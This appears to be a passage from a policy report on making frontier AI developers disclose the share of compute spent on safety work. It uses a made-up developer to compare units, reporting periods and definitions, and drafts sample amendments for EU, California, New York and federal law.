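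The European Commission and New York's new AI office could make some of these changes themselves, but California and Congress would each have to pass a law. A California bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would go further than ARI's blueprint. It would make leading developers publish monthly reports on how much compute they use for safety work and how much for advancing capabilities, according to Focal News. The bill also contains the proposed cap on compute for self-improving AI.

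### The unit

FLOP work better for measuring a single training run than a whole company's compute use. Developers can get chip-hours from the software that assigns jobs to chips, but they need a utilization figure for every job to convert those into FLOP. FLOP also give less weight to work that uses chips inefficiently. Suppose the made-up developer's chips reach 40% of their peak speed in the final run, 20% in other research and when serving customers, and 10% in safety experiments, because those are small. Safety experiments take 4% of its chip-hours but would account for only 1.9% of its FLOP.

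Chip-hours can overstate safety's share of computing power if a company gives its safety team older chips, as OpenAI reportedly did with its Superalignment team. An Nvidia A100, from the generation before the H100, has about a third of the H100's peak speed. If the developer's 4,000 safety chips were A100s and the other 96,000 were H100s, safety would account for 4% of the chip-hours but only 1.3% of the computing power. An amendment can fix this by requiring developers to weight each chip-hour by the chip's peak speed in one specified number format.

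Spending in dollars measures something different from compute. Casper and colleagues point out that machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while human-written data is expensive and takes none. A safety team that pays experts to attack a model would show high spending but few chip-hours. Dollars work best for services bought from another company, because the developer has the invoice even if it doesn't know how much compute the supplier used.

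### The total and the period

The made-up developer's safety share is 4% of all compute, 6.7% of research and training together, or 8% of research alone, and each of these totals has a weakness. If the developer bought 40,000 more chips to serve new customers, safety's share of all compute would fall from 4% to 2.9%, even though the safety team had lost no compute. Its share of research and training together would stay at 6.7%.

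Safety's share of research compute depends heavily on when the company trains its big models. The final training run occupies 40,000 chips for one quarter, which leaves 20,000 for research. In the other three quarters, research has 60,000. If safety uses 4,000 chips all year, its share is 20% in the training quarter and 6.7% in the others.

The combined total for research and training is therefore the best one for comparing companies with each other or with themselves a year earlier. But developers should report the amount for every category, so that readers can calculate the other shares and notice when capabilities research grows faster than safety research.

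The law should also specify the reporting period. Anthropic's published figure covers one week that the company chose. The made-up developer could lend its safety team 20,000 chips for a week, give it about 3,700 for the rest of the year, and truthfully report that the team used 20% of all compute that week, even though the average for the year would be 4%. Requiring figures for consecutive calendar quarters would prevent this and match the default schedule of the internal-use summaries in California and New York. Monthly reports, as in the California bill, would reveal changes sooner, but the figures would vary more as experiments started and finished.

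### What counts as safety work?

Published proposals offer several definitions that a statute could borrow, but none is ready to use unchanged.

The strictest exemption is the one Casper and colleagues proposed for work that only reduces risks to society and doesn't add capabilities. It excludes most product work but doesn't specify which risks count.

ARI has a reporting category for "safety, evaluation, and oversight" and leaves the details to a regulator. Elsewhere in its blueprint it lists five risks that every developer's safety framework would have to address:

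- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive hacking
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence operations
- autonomy, including misalignment and loss of control

A drafter could define safety work as work to assess or reduce these five. The fields that qualify for ARI's proposed tax credit are too broad for this purpose.

California and New York already define catastrophic risk, and companies have written their frameworks around that definition. Reusing it would save years of argument, although the definition leaves out most manipulation. Because it refers to risks from frontier models, companies might not know whether to count alignment experiments on small models or research for models they have yet to build, so an amendment should explicitly include both.

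The Institute for Security and Technology sees a drawback in the narrow definition of safety in OpenAI's federal blueprint, which covers only catastrophic risks and leaves out harms such as fraud and discrimination. The institute also considers a narrow mandate easier to administer in principle. A narrow definition is probably better for measuring how a company divides its research, because a broad category can grow without any increase in work on catastrophic risks.

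Combining the strict purpose test with the states' definition of risk gives something like this:

> *Illustration:* "Safety compute" means computation used only to assess, understand or reduce catastrophic risk from present or future AI models, and not reasonably expected to make a model more capable. "Dual-purpose compute" means computation used to reduce that risk that is also expected to make a model more capable.

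The second category is needed because much work serves both purposes. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its users didn't want, and also makes it a better product. Suppose work of this kind accounts for 6 of the 46 percentage points that the made-up developer spends on other research.

| What the developer counts as safety | Share of all compute | Share of research and training | Share of research alone |
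|---|---|---|---|
| Only tests of current models | 1% | 1.7% | 2% |
| All its safety research | 4% | 6.7% | 8% |
| Safety research and half of the dual-purpose work | 7% | 11.7% | 14% |
| Safety research and all of the dual-purpose work | 10% | 16.7% | 20% |

Counting half of dual-purpose work as safety would be arbitrary, since a developer could defend a third or two thirds just as easily. If the developer instead reports the two on separate lines, such as 4% for safety and 6% for dual-purpose work, readers can use the figures without first agreeing on how to divide the 6%. The developer would still have a reason to move projects from the dual-purpose line to the safety line, so the law could require a short written justification for each large project listed under safety. The developer should also label projects before they start, when it doesn't yet know which label will look best.

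An amendment would also need a rule for the filters that screen customers' requests. These filters use 2,000 of the chips that serve customers, so counting them raises safety's share to 6% of all compute. If the developer counted them but divided by research compute alone, it would report 12%, even though the filters aren't part of research. The amendment should require that any compute counted as safety also be included in the total used to calculate the percentage.

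### Readers and records

The Institute for Security and Technology says that, to work, a disclosure rule needs defined fields, a set level of detail, a schedule, a place to file, someone to rule on disputed redactions, and a complete copy for a regulator. California's SB 53 provides some of these for the documents companies must publish, but it doesn't require companies to file the unredacted text with the state, and it doesn't name anyone to settle redaction disputes before they reach court.

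The objections to disclosure are weaker if the regulator gets the chip-hours and the public gets percentages a few months later. The public figures should cover capabilities research as well as safety research, since a rising safety share doesn't by itself mean less capabilities work.

To make the figures checkable, a developer would need to record the project, label, chip type, number of chips and duration of every job, along with any later change of label. An examiner could then check a sample of the records. Suppose the examiner drew 400 of the made-up developer's safety jobs at random, with larger jobs more likely to be drawn, and decided that 60 were mislabeled. That is 15%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the best estimate of the safety share would fall from 4% to 3.4%. The examiner could look for safety work the developer had missed by drawing a second sample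 from the jobs under other labels.

Even honest records will contain estimates. Casper and colleagues compare these to the "fair value" of assets in financial accounts and suggest that regulators publish acceptable methods and margins of error. The EU's 30% margin for training compute, if applied here, would allow the developer to report anything from 2.8% to 5.2% for safety. Regulators could then detect a doubling of the safety share, but not a cut of a quarter.

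### A separate measure of AI labor

An hour of work by an AI agent can take almost any amount of compute. Suppose one of the made-up developer's agents writes code at 50 tokens a second for an hour. At 2 × 10^11 operations per token and 20% utilization:

180,000 tokens × 2 × 10^11 ÷ (10^15 × 0.20 × 3,600) ≈ 0.05 chip-hours

Another agent writes very little but starts an experiment that uses 64 chips for the hour. Both agents have done one agent-hour of work, but the second has used more than a thousand times as much compute.

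Reporting only agent-hours would therefore not reveal that a company gave its safety agents no chips for experiments. Compute figures alone would understate oversight that uses few chips. A thousand agents reviewing other agents' code for an hour might use only 50 chip-hours, less than the single experiment, although they could be doing most of the company's oversight that day.

Tokens are easy to count, but a small model can produce ten times as many as a large one for the same compute, and the small model's tokens may be worth less. Estimates of how long the same work would have taken people depend on the company's judgment, so ARI would accept them only as a supplement.

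An amendment could require developers to report three figures for each category of work: the chip-hours that ran the agents, the chip-hours of experiments the agents started on their own, and the agent-hours. The agent-hours should exclude time spent waiting for results, or an agent with one overnight experiment would be counted as working all night. Chan and colleagues think such measures work best in combination, since no single one tracks automation perfectly. They also note that AI systems leave extensive logs, which can make their work easier to audit than people's.

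Safety's share of AI labor has to be measured separately from its share of all compute, because one can change while the other stays the same. At the made-up developer, agents working on their own use 1,000 of the safety chips and 10,000 of the other research chips, so safety gets 9% of the compute used for AI labor. If the developer reassigned those 1,000 safety chips from the agents to human safety researchers, safety would still get 4% of all compute, but its share of AI labor would drop to zero.

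This approach also avoids a problem in OpenAI's blueprint, which would have developers track their progress toward AI that improves itself. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that a duty to monitor something can't bind anyone until there is an agreed way to measure it. A company can start counting chip-hours and agent-hours now, although they don't measure how close it is to self-improving AI.

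### Who can make each change?

| Change | Who can make it | Does it need a legislature? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard methods for figures the EU already requires | European Commission | No, but Parliament or the Council can block it |
| New figures about a model in the EU's documentation | European Commission | No, but Parliament or the Council can block it |
| A company-wide report under the EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council | Yes |
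| Company-wide figures in the EU's Code of Practice | AI Office and the companies that sign | No |
| A new report under SB 53 | California Legislature | Yes |
| A new report under the RAISE Act | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | No |
| A federal report | Congress | Yes |

### The European Union

The Commission can change parts of the AI Act through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council (the member states' governments) objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Under its Article 53(5) power to set calculation methods, it could require every provider to calculate training compute the same way, or perhaps to itemize it by stage. Itemizing would show how much of a final run's compute went to teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests.

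Article 53(6) is more useful because it lets the Commission amend the EU AI Act's annex itself in response to technological developments. The spread of AI research agents since 2024 should qualify as such a development. A new item would fit most naturally in the annex's second section, which applies only to models with systemic risk and already covers testing and alignment.

For example, an amendment could add this item to Annex XI, Section 2: "For each calendar quarter, the chip-hours used to evaluate the model, to run AI agents based on it for the provider's own research and development, and to monitor those agents."

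The made-up developer would report about 22 million chip-hours a quarter for the 10,000 chips that run its coding agents and 1.1 million for the 500 chips used to monitor those agents.

The Commission probably couldn't use this route to obtain a company's overall safety share. Article 53 requires documentation of a *model*, and a delegated act can change only the non-essential parts of a law. A duty to report on all of a company's research would look like a new obligation, so Parliament and the Council would have to enact it. They can act fairly quickly. The Digital Omnibus, for example, became law about eight months after the Commission proposed it.

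The Code of Practice isn't subject to these limits because companies choose whether to sign it. Its Safety and Security chapter already commits signatories to provide compute for managing risk, and a revision could add a commitment to report how much they provide.

An amendment to the Safety and Security chapter could read, "Signatories will state in their Framework the chip-hours they used in each of the past four quarters for safety, dual-purpose work, other research, training and services to customers."

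This would cover xAI, which signed only that chapter, but not Meta. A company that disliked the new text could also decline to sign it, so the AI Office would have to weigh better figures against the risk of losing signatories.

### California

SB 53's built-in process for updates doesn't cover new reporting duties. The Department of Technology's mandate for yearly recommendations covers only the definitions that decide which companies have to report. The Office of Emergency Services can adopt regulations under the law only to let companies follow equivalent federal rules on incidents instead of California's.

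Requiring developers to report compute would therefore take a bill. The California Legislature has already accepted the general argument for mandatory reporting, since its findings in SB 53 call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" by frontier developers. The simplest change would be to add a compute table to the internal-use summaries that companies already send.

> *Illustration, for section 22757.12(d):* With each summary, and at least once every calendar quarter, a large frontier developer shall transmit a table showing the chip-hours it used for safety, dual-purpose work, other research, training, and serving customers, and the work that AI agents performed in each category.

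The amendment includes the words "at least once every calendar quarter" because SB 53 lets companies choose another schedule. The existing penalty for failing to transmit a required document would already cover the table. To keep the table confidential, legislators would have to extend the law's exemption from public-records requests and include findings that justify the secrecy, as California's constitution requires.

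The Keeping Human Control of AI Act takes the public route. Independent evaluators would verify the monthly reports. State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta introduced the act on 7 December 2026. In *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, Becker presents it as a way to make safety keep pace with innovation.

How informative the reports are will depend heavily on the amendment's exact wording. Focal News describes reports on developers' most advanced models. If the duty applies to particular models, the made-up developer might leave out the 3,000 chips it uses for research on aligning future models. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), published a day later, describes reports on how developers use computing power in general. Those reports would be much more informative.

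The two articles also differ on the bill's limits. The first describes a standing cap on compute for self-improving AI. According to the second, the Office of Emergency Services could intervene only after certain findings. It could then also require developers to dedicate a percentage of their compute to reducing risk.

In either case, how a developer labels its compute would affect whether it complies. Suppose the office set the minimum at 10%. The made-up developer, at 4%, could comply without reallocating any compute by classifying its six percentage points of dual-purpose work as risk reduction. A bill with limits and minimums therefore needs a stricter definition of safety work and better auditing than one that only requires disclosure.

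The state doesn't yet have a system for that auditing. Two laws from September are meant to create one (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit, the criteria for approving verification organizations are due on 1 May 2027, and the registry of auditors starts in 2029 (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Another new bill, the Assure Act, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). Those auditors would be well placed to check the records behind a compute report.

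Moses explains that California's laws usually take effect the January after they pass, so a bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028. To start sooner, it would need an urgency clause and a two-thirds vote. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reported in August that OpenAI had asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", but the request was about incidents and models in training, not compute.

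In their Carnegie study, Ziosi et al. expect California's early implementation choices to shape its approach for years. If the first reports use a poor definition of safety, later ones will probably keep it so that the figures remain comparable.

### New York

New York's new office can add a compute report by regulation once the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Since the act's definitions match SB 53's, the office could use the same table as California.

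For example, a regulation under the RAISE Act could say, "Within 30 days after each calendar quarter, a large frontier developer shall file a table of its compute and AI labor by category. Within six months after the quarter, it shall publish each category's percentage of the total."

California, New York and Illinois all regulate through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). If a table worked in New York, the other two states could adopt it, though California's legislature would have to do so by bill. Companies would also have a reason to prefer one common format to three slightly different ones.

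A regulation would be easier to correct than a statute. If the first filings showed that companies interpreted "dual-purpose" in incompatible ways, the office could propose a clearer definition without waiting for a legislative session.

### Congress

The FRONTIER Act's quarterly summary of risks from internal use is the best place for a federal clause, because large frontier developers would already be writing the summary and officials would have to review it. If the bill lapses in January 2027, its sponsors could add the clause when they reintroduce the bill.

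For the internal-use summary, an amendment could say, "The summary shall state how many chip-hours the developer used in the preceding calendar quarter for safety, dual-purpose work, other research, training, and services to customers. For each category, it shall also state the chip-hours used to run AI agents, the chip-hours used by experiments those agents started, and the agent-hours worked."

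Leaving the measurement rules to a regulator, as ARI proposes, risks delay. The Institute for Security and Technology cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. Congress could avoid this by writing into the bill a temporary definition of safety compute that applies until the regulator adopts its own. President Biden's 2023 order did the same with its threshold of 10^26 operations, and the government was able to send its first survey within three months.

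The bill would also need an exception to its ban on state transparency rules if Congress wanted New York or California to keep collecting these figures. Without that exception, a weak federal reporting requirement could replace stronger state requirements.
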